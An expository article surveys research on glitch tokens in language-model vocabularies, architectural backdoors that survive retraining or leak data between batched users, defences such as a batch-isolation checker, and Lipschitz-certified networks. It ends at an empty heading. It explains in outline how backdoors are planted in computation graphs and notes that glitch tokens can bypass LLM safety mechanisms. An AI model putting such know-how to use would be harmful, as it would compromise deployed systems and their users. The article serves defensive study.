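Transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two normally receive text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some entries hardly ever occur in training. When a prompt contains one of these entries, the model can misspell it, replace it with another word or write about something unrelated. Researchers call these entries glitch tokens.

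### How a token goes untrained

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (one per English letter) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. If the sample is "the then the", it might first add "th" to the vocabulary, then "the", then "then", keeping the shorter pieces as well. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

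Each entry has its own row in the embedding table, and the model's first step replaces every token with its row. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. The gradient for row $E_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = i} g_t$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the numbers entering the first layer there. If token $i$ doesn't occur in the batch, the sum is empty and the row learns nothing. It stays at its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. If weight decay removes 0.001% of a row per step, only 0.7% is left after 500,000 steps. Either way, the layers above never learned to handle this input.

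Most models use a second table to compute the logits, though some use the same table for input and output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that training does change the rows for unused tokens in this output table. At every position, training lowers the logits of all tokens except the correct next one, and an unused token is never correct, so its logit is only ever lowered. The model therefore has trouble both processing the token as input and producing it as output.

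Byte-pair encoding leaves many barely trained tokens in the vocabulary when it merges fragments into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer rarely produces on its own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space after "The", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became one token, and the model wrote about curry.

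### The 7,895 glitch tokens of 2024

Li and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 and sorted them into five types:

- joined words, such as "ByPrimaryKey"
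- letters that form no word, such as "davidjl"
- strings of punctuation and other symbols
- mixtures of letters and symbols
- strings with characters outside basic English text, such as "réalis"

Symbol strings made up 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens but only 5% of those in the smaller Llama 2, where strings with non-English characters were the largest group. The table shows how three of the models responded when they failed to repeat a token.

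| Response | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeating the question or asking for clarification | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| A misspelling of the token | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| An unrelated word | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The definition of a glitch token is broad, and it probably includes some ordinary tokens whose letters the model can't count. Glitch tokens made up about 2% to 3% of the text in three popular training datasets, and tokens that common can hardly all be under-trained.

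*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B's internal activity on 6,425 tokens it could not repeat, known as glitch tokens, with its activity on the same number of normal tokens. The attention weights were distributed differently for the two groups. Values in the feed-forward networks were widely scattered for glitch tokens but clustered together for normal ones. The differences were largest in the later layers, from the 19th onwards, which suggests that the model amplifies the initial fault. Qwen and Mistral models showed similar differences.

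### Finding glitch tokens

Testing every vocabulary entry is slow, so Land and Bartolo first use the model's embedding tables to narrow the search. They look for unusually small rows in the input table or, if the model uses the same table for input and output, rows that point in the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. On the open model OLMo v1.7, this method found 175 of the 191 under-trained tokens identified by testing all 49,575 candidates.

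GlitchHunter, a method by Li and colleagues, groups tokens whose embedding rows are close together, tests 5% of each group, and discards the groups where it finds no glitch tokens. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. It found 63% of the glitch tokens on average and took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token.

GlitchProber tests 10% of the vocabulary and trains a classifier to recognise the abnormal internal activity that glitch tokens cause. It then applies the classifier to the remaining tokens and confirms each suspected glitch token with a prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on five models, GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens in about an hour and a half on average. GlitchHunter found 27% in about eight hours, and testing every token took 27 hours. GlitchHunter did much worse than in its own paper, perhaps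 because the models and tests were partly different.

Gradient search looks for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction uncertain. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 1.39 if four tokens share it equally. The search uses the gradient to find nearby tokens that are likely to raise the entropy, then tests them. Across ten models, this method was more accurate than earlier ones and needed fewer queries.

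These methods all need a model's weights, so Land and Bartolo tested closed models on tokens they had found in open models with the same tokenizer. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens.

Counts from different studies are hard to compare. For versions of Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens, Li and colleagues' figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found 6,425. Land and Bartolo's test is the strictest and the best guide to how many vocabulary entries went untrained. It typically flags 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

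### Models released in 2026

Open models released in 2026 still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on repeating, spelling and counting characters. The table compares three models from 2026 with an older one.

| Model | Entries that fail any task | Entries the model can't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |
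| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 17.2% | 9.1% |

The Qwen models had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

There is less evidence about closed models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes a vocabulary of 201,088 entries that extends the one used for GPT-4o. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the public embedding table of gpt-oss to find strings that GPT-5 handles incorrectly. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people". A reader of the article cautioned that many factors affect the size of a row in the embedding table, so size alone is weak evidence of how often a token occurred in training.

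Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but their references don't establish this. The one for GPT-6 is a user's report of endless repetition, which can have other causes. The one for Claude, Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a failure to keep track of who is speaking rather than a badly trained vocabulary entry. The model continues an unfinished prompt as if it were writing the user's message.

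Glitch tokens can enter a prompt by accident, for instance in a product name or a piece of code. Five models failed at least one of three practical tasks for 70.7% of the glitch tokens in a sample. The tasks were answering a question about the name, copying it exactly and completing code that contains it. Attackers can also use glitch tokens. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that these tokens can bypass safety mechanisms in many models, including commercial ones.

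### Reading the same text in other pieces

A glitch token's text can usually be written with other tokens, just as "cat" can be one token or three single-letter tokens. This helps only if the model can read the unusual version. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split the prompts of 20 benchmarks into tokens in ways the models had not seen in training. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

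| Model | Random splitting | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some unusual ways of splitting text into tokens even helped. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

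These models were all tuned to follow instructions. Models without this tuning produced garbled text such as "haviin" when their input was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the oddly split text as misspelled. An untuned model continues in the same style, while a tuned one has learned to write its answer separately from the question.

### Repairing a frozen model

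Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can fix the problem by leaving the token's text in smaller pieces, but it can also break normal tokens. For example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting "rastructure" also removes "Infrastructure". On Qwen3.8-27B, this repair fixed 40.7% of the glitch tokens and broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of faulty entries rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

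GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces a glitch token only when it appears in the finished sequence. For each glitch token, it searches for combinations of normal tokens that spell the same text, and tests up to eight promising ones on the model. A candidate must pass three basic tests. It then gets the score

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

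Here $m = 12$ is the number of further test prompts, and the original token passed $m_+$ of them. The candidate fixes $N_{\text{fix}}$ prompts, breaks $N_{\text{reg}}$, and adds $\Delta$ tokens. Suppose the original passed four prompts, and a candidate with two extra tokens fixes six others. It scores 0.495 if it breaks none, but −0.005 if it breaks one. The system adopts the best candidate only if it scores above 0.05 and passes four more prompts.

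Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. It leaves inputs without glitch tokens unchanged. Splitting glitch tokens into individual characters or bytes repaired at most 54% of them on the three models tested, so the choice of pieces affects how many tokens are repaired.

Three earlier methods, which change the model's internal values or weights, had repair rates of 24.6% to 70.7% in the same test. The best of them had a higher rate, 86.9%, in its own paper (Fan, Li and Li, 2026, *GlitchCleaner*), so GlitchPatch's lead may depend partly on the test. GlitchPatch's success rate comes from the same three kinds of task that it uses to choose replacements, although the wording differs. On the practical tasks, it raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so many errors remained.

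Building the replacement table takes 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight graphics processors, and using it slows the model by less than 0.1% on average. Developers must rebuild the table whenever the weights or the tokenizer change. The method also can't repair tokens with no alternative spelling, which make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

### Preventing glitch tokens

Developers can avoid most under-trained tokens by building the tokenizer from the model's own training data. GPT-J and Pythia 6.7B are similar in size, and both were trained on a text collection called The Pile. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, while Pythia's was built from The Pile. Land and Bartolo checked about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed that 200 were under-trained in GPT-J and only 14 in Pythia. Changing the tokenizer thus removed most of the fault on the same data, which makes the fault a weakness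 of the design. OLMo v1.7, which uses Pythia's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178 confirmed under-trained tokens.

Even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on matching data, one unusual document can add barely trained tokens to the vocabulary. A single file that repeats a long string of placeholder text put several useless entries into the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for code. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can influence which tokens the tokenizer merges, and doing a small training run before the main one to reveal unused tokens.

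Pruning the vocabulary is another option. Some entries, such as more than 1,400 emoji in Cohere's Command R models, are safe to remove because the tokenizer can never produce them. Removing a fragment is riskier because longer tokens may depend on it, but if this is done before training, the model can still learn the new way of splitting text. A smaller vocabulary can also contain more glitch tokens. ChatGLM2 has half as many entries as its predecessor, yet Li and colleagues' figures imply that its glitch tokens rose from about 1,200 to 5,300. Other changes between the two models may have contributed.

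Models that read bytes need only 256 entries for text, so they have no rare words or leftover fragments in their vocabulary. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, so their entries stay untrained, but a developer can remove them or reject invalid input. The main drawback of these models is that they are slower, because a ten-letter English word that might be one token becomes ten. Land and Bartolo note that special layers at the start and end of a model can recover some of the lost speed, but in 2024 the vast majority of models still used tokenizers.

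## Backdoors hidden in a network's architecture

The weaknesses described so far are accidental, but someone can also build one into a design on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a secret pattern, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the network works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

### Data, weights and computation graph

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that the network learns to link the trigger to a wrong answer, or by editing the weights of a trained network. The attacker can also add operations to the computation graph. This graph is the machine-readable form of the architecture and lists the network's operations and how data flows between them.

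Retraining from scratch replaces every weight but leaves the graph as it was. In the simplest case, the backdoored network computes

$$F_\theta(x) + h(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $h$ is an added part that has none. Retraining changes $\theta$ and cannot change $h$. If $h(x)$ is zero for every training example, it also has no effect on the loss or the gradients, so the network never learns to cancel it.

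Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced this kind of backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) and compared it with the two older kinds. They first measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best of 50 attempts at each attack. Next they fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. Finally, they discarded the weights of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and retrained the same architectures to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities.

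| Location of the backdoor | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | — | — |
| Training data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

On the face data, the trigger cut the architecturally backdoored network's accuracy to the level of random guessing, about an eighth of normal. The comparison used clean data for retraining. A defender who reused a poisoned dataset would restore the data backdoor.

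This first version slightly lowered the network's normal accuracy, and it could cause errors but not control which wrong answer the network gave. It also reacted faintly to some ordinary images, so the network could learn to counteract it during training. In the version published in 2023, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a variant that forces an answer the attacker chooses. It still worked every time after retraining, but it needs an unusual output layer that is easier to spot.

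### How the threat widened

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They showed that a backdoor can respond to any pattern the attacker chooses and proved that it can survive any amount of retraining. If the added part never reacts to ordinary data, training a network with it produces the same weights, bit for bit, as training without it. An attacker can also add the part to an already trained network. A ResNet-18 classifier kept its accuracy of about 93% after such a change.

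Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can spot a backdoor by reading a model's code. Eleven computer science students and doctoral candidates had two minutes per model and knew that it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 37% of 30 reviews of tampered models, and suspected harmless code in 40% of 25 reviews of clean ones. The researchers call the evidence anecdotal because the group was small. A serious security review would also take far longer than two minutes.

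The added operations can enter at other stages too. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes compromised compilers that insert the operations after training, so the source code looks clean. It also describes attacks on automated architecture search, in which the attacker changes the search's scoring to favour vulnerable designs. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried such a search, the backdoors it found were weak, and fine-tuning removed them within a few passes through the data.

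All these attacks change the answer to an input that the attacker controls or can mark. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that a tampered graph can also move data between users whose requests share a batch. The attacker can then read or replace another user's answer. In some mixture-of-experts models, one user's requests can accidentally interfere with another's when experts fill up, but in this attack the attacker deliberately builds the connection between users, and the attack works even in models without experts.

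### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also developed a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines the graph before anyone uses the model. It tries to prove non-interference, meaning that each user's output depends only on that user's own input. It works in three stages:

1. It gives each user in the batch a number and attaches that number, as a label, to every value in the user's input. The model's weights get a neutral label.
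2. It follows the labels through the graph, using a rule for each type of operation. ReLU passes on its input's label. Addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds, and matrix multiplication combines the labels of everything that enters each sum. An operation that only rearranges values moves their labels in the same way.
3. It checks the labels on the outputs. If every value in a user's output carries only that user's label, the graph is safe for batching. If another label appears, the checker reports a possible leak.

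A full list of labels for every value would take too much memory in a large batch, so the checker keeps only the smallest and the largest label. It combines two values with the rule

$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = (\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d))$$

A value that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1). Weights have the neutral label $(+\infty, -\infty)$, so multiplying the value by a weight leaves its label unchanged. Adding a value from user 3 gives (1, 3), and the different minimum and maximum show that the users' data has mixed. The label doesn't show whether user 2 is also involved, but detecting the mixing doesn't require that. Later operations can't hide the mixing, because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise.

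The checker also marks random values. For instance, if a random number determines which value an operation copies, the checker has to allow for every possible choice.

Labels record possible influence, so the method can raise false alarms. Suppose a graph subtracts user 2's value from itself and adds the result, which is always zero, to user 1's value. The label becomes (1, 2), although user 2 has no effect. But the checker can prove that a graph has no leak, which testing with sample inputs can't do. Such proofs are rarely practical for ordinary software, where the path through a program can depend on the data in complicated ways, but model graphs have much simpler control flow.

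### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only the graph. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server forms batches and returns answers correctly, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that software outside the graph keeps each user's stored keys and values separate from other users'. They leave out side channels, such as computation time, which can reveal information about another request.

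Each proof also holds for only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could be inactive at the size someone checked but work at another, so developers need to check every size they deploy. The checker reads only ONNX, an open file format for model graphs, and can't handle models whose internal array sizes depend on the data. In the researchers' survey of public models, it also relied on ONNX's own tools for validating files and working out array sizes. ONNX acknowledges that both tools have had only limited formal verification.

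A graph that passes can still contain a backdoor if the trigger and the altered answer belong to the same user, because no data then crosses between users. For example, a road camera that misreads any number plate next to a certain sticker would pass.

### Accidental leaks through number compression

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 collections on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 received neither result. The analysis could run only on files with valid contents, fixed array sizes, an identifiable batch dimension and a labelling rule for every operation. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes each.

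The leaks were unintentional and came from one standard operation that compresses numbers to eight bits while the model runs. According to ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, the operation's documentation, it divides all the numbers by a common scale:

$$\text{scale} = \frac{\max(0, \max x) - \min(0, \min x)}{255}$$

The operation takes the maximum and minimum over the whole array $x$, which holds every user's numbers in the batch. Suppose user A's numbers lie between 0 and 2.55. If A is alone in the batch, the scale is 0.01, and the operation stores 1.23 as 123, which stands for exactly 1.23. If the batch also includes user B, whose numbers reach 25.5, the scale becomes 0.1, and the operation stores A's 1.23 as 12, which stands for 1.2. B's input therefore changes A's numbers, whatever the model's weights are.

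Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be difficult to exploit. The only information that passes between users at this step is the range of the numbers. But an extreme input from one user can make another's answer less accurate, and a developer who tests requests one at a time won't see this effect. Computing a separate scale for each user, or fixing the scale before deployment, would remove the dependence.

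### Inspecting the graph

Other defences look for backdoors in general by inspecting the architecture. The part an attacker adds must use values whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, and after a few trained layers the internal values mean something different in every training run. Langford and colleagues therefore advise inspectors to concentrate on operations that act on the raw input, the final output or a part with frozen weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting designs with an unexplained direct path from input to output.

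But large legitimate networks also contain many such paths. Langford and colleagues show that part of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks much like a backdoor. Some tools for drawing network diagrams also leave out operations without weights, which are the ones an attacker would add. Banning suspicious combinations of operations doesn't help much, because an attacker can get the same effect with many others.

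Automatic scanners have the same difficulty. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, which explains one scanner's warning, says an architectural backdoor is typically a parallel path from input to output. In *security warning on model.onnx*, the Hugging Face user hugging-joe asked Minish Lab's developers about this warning on one of their models. They replied that they believed it was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unconventional but harmless design, and pointed to their public conversion code.

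Testers can instead search for the trigger by trying many inputs. Childress and colleagues note that this can confirm a backdoor but works less well when several conditions must hold at once to activate it. Formal proofs that no trigger exists near a given input don't yet scale to large models.

Langford and colleagues also tried adding small trainable layers before and after a suspect network. The layers distort the input, so the trigger may no longer match. They disrupted the backdoors in the study with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers describe the protection as partial.

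### Trusted sources and known definitions

A developer can compare a model's graph with a trusted definition of the same architecture, or load the weights into that definition and discard the supplied graph, along with any operations added to it. Both methods fail if the trusted definition was also tampered with, or if a compromised compiler adds the operations again later. Legitimate differences between graphs also make comparison difficult. Langford and colleagues point out that popular implementations of ResNet-18 differ from the original and from each other, and compilers rearrange graphs. New designs may have no independent definition to compare with.

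Replacing the graph also leaves any backdoor in the weights in place. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that even a person with all the weights can't detect, because the backdoored weights are statistically almost the same as honestly trained ones. Building the model from a known definition and retraining it on clean data would remove both kinds of backdoor, but few organisations can afford to retrain a large language model.

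Digital signatures show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. They don't protect against a dishonest publisher or an insider who changes the model before signing. Langford and colleagues conclude that trust in a model requires a record of its origin that covers the architecture and tools as well as the data and weights. Childress and colleagues add that such records create organisational work and don't cover tampered hardware.

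### Evidence of real attacks

Childress and colleagues reported in 2025 that no public analysis had shown anyone could trigger the suspicious branches found in public models. Elsewhere, their survey calls some of these cases confirmed, but it cites scanner warnings as evidence. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* lists an NVIDIA model as "suspicious" for an architectural backdoor after a July 2026 scan, but doesn't show a trigger or any harmful behaviour.

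The largest published figures are of little use in measuring this threat. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That total covers every kind of problem the company's scanner looks for, including files that could run harmful code, and the company doesn't say how many of the issues were architectural.

Attacks through executable code are much better documented than architectural backdoors. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a system that monitored more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's own scanning had not marked as unsafe. An attacker who can run code on a victim's computer has little need for a hidden branch in the graph, so such a branch is more useful when the victim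 accepts only file formats that can't run code.

To plant a backdoor in the architecture, an attacker must change the model's graph before deployment. The people who could do so include those who write or publish model code, convert models to other formats, maintain compilers or host the finished service. Küchler and colleagues think code review may deter employees of the leading AI companies, and they see the main risk in third parties who convert or fine-tune models and upload the results. The attacker must also get the trigger into the deployed model's input. Stealing a particular person's data through a shared batch is harder than spying on whoever happens to be in it, because the attacker doesn't control whose requests share the batch.

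## Choosing an architecture and limiting its sensitivity

A developer who has ruled out tampering still has to choose an architecture. Rankings of published models are a poor guide because the models usually differ in size and training as well as design. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant offers a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the network's answer.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

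Early studies suggested that vision transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, reports that many of these studies compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, under matched training conditions. The transformer's advantage disappeared, and convolutional networks sometimes did better against strong gradient-based attacks. Transformers were also harder to train on adversarial examples, and training could collapse without careful adjustments.

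Transformers kept an advantage on images unlike their training data. Mondal and Jagtap credit this result to Paul and Chen, who tested transformers and convolutional networks on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, a transformer was 28.1% accurate, compared with 6.5% for a similar pretrained ResNet. That test puts ResNets at a disadvantage because it was built from photographs that a ResNet had misclassified, but transformers also did better on the other two sets. Mondal and Jagtap attribute the advantage to transformers relying more on an object's overall shape and less on fine texture.

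Perturbations made to fool one of the two families rarely fool the other, so a system that combines both is harder to attack without access to its gradients.

More recent comparisons do not always train the models in the same way. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested three models that match pictures with text on images corrupted in ways suited to six fields, such as medicine and driving. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least. ALIGN uses a convolutional network for images, but it was also trained on different data, so the result doesn't show that convolution made it less robust.

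Among versions of CLIP, larger models were generally more robust. Higher input resolution helped in some fields but hurt under the heavy noise in the ranking of 1,174 classifiers, so the best resolution depends on the expected corruption. One of the study's measures is how often a corruption changes the model's predicted label. It can be calculated without knowing the correct labels, but a model that gave every image the same label would score perfectly.

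### Orthogonal layers

The bounds of successive layers multiply because each layer can magnify the change it receives from the one before. The product often overestimates the network's sensitivity, since one layer may shrink what another stretches. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return the original numbers and so have a constant of 1.

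Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. It follows that

$$\|Wx\|^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|^2$$

so the layer rotates or reflects its input without changing any length or distance. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5. A chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1. Layers that shrink their input also keep the constant below 1, but twenty layers that each shrink all differences by 10% leave only 12% of the difference between a cat and a dog.

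The activation functions between layers also affect the bound on a network's sensitivity. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, puts the Lipschitz constant of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, at about 1.13, so twenty GELU layers would multiply the bound by about 11.5. ReLU doesn't raise the bound, but it loses information because it turns every negative number, such as −3 or −1, into zero. Designers often prefer functions that preserve more information, such as one that sorts pairs of numbers.

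An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this:

- Add a penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and $I$ to the training loss. This brings the matrix close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it.
- Compute $W$ from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as $W = e^{\theta - \theta^\top}$. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle training can adjust freely.
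- Start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each training step. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

### From a lead to a certificate

A certificate is a distance within which the network's answer provably can't change. It follows from the lead $M$ of the top logit over the runner-up. If the network's constant is $L$, a change $\delta$ to the input moves the list of logits by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The lead falls fastest when the top logit drops by some amount $a$ and the runner-up rises by $a$. This movement has length $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and reduces the lead by $2a$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times its length. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

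$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and its top score leads the runner-up by 0.5, no change to the input of Euclidean size below $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35, can alter the answer. Calculating this distance takes only one ordinary run of the network. If the best known bound on the constant were a million, the same lead would certify a distance of only 0.00000035.

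A large lead is little evidence of robustness unless the network's constant is small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a lead of 10.2, but a change of size 0.07 was enough to remove it. For the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a certified distance of 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

A network with bounded sensitivity must still learn to score the correct class well above the others, or its certificates can be close to zero. One method subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ from the correct class's logit during training, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired certified distance. The original logit then has to exceed every other logit by at least $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. Training for a larger distance usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, a trade-off similar to the one between accuracy and stability in medical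 imaging.

Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works with any architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the majority prediction. If the majority is clear, the method guarantees that changes to the image below a certain size won't alter the result. This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each image requires thousands of runs of the network.

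### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to two billion weights. Earlier designs of this kind mostly had fewer than 100 million. During training, LipNeXt multiplies its matrices by small rotations, approximating each rotation with a few matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

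The network has no convolutions or attention. A convolution could break the strict preservation of distances. For example, averaging two neighbours turns the row 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. To combine information from neighbouring positions, the network instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without these shifts, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct, certified label fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

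The table gives the main results. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the label is correct and the certificate reaches the stated distance.

| Training data | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Distance | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 0.14 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 and generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
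| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger distance | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

On clean ImageNet images, LipNeXt is much less accurate than ordinary networks. The three vision transformers that differed only in patch size scored 24 to 29 points higher, though differences in training may explain part of the gap. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the WideResNet with batch normalisation was about 3 points more accurate than the best LipNeXt, even without generated images.

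The certified distances are also small. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.14 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value can move by only 0.65 of a step. Moving a 32-pixel-high black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel is a change of size 9.8, so a certified classifier can still change its label after such a shift.

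Hu and colleagues also collected results for earlier designs. These results suggest that the type of layer matters less than the rest of the network and the training data. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.14 for four types of layer with a constant of 1. The original networks had 18 to 236 million weights. The later networks had 59 to 83 million weights, and all of these later networks trained on additional generated images.

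| Layer type | Original network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| LOT | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| SLL | 64.8% | 76.8% |

Every layer type gained at least 12 points, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 3.4 points to 1.8. Their ranking also changed, so someone who chose a layer from the original results would have picked the wrong one for the later set-up. More data probably accounts for much of the gain, since Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

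### Certificates and rounding

The proof behind a certificate uses exact numbers, but the program that computes the certificate rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the software for GloRo, an earlier certified design, found errors an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

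The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, creates a similar risk. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. If the calculation stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified distance is too large. For example, an estimate of 0.5 for a true constant of 1 would double the certified distance. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this error.

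LipNeXt trains in bfloat16 for speed, but Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. A developer who relies on certificates needs to check the finished weights in higher precision and allow for rounding.

### Why attention has no finite bound

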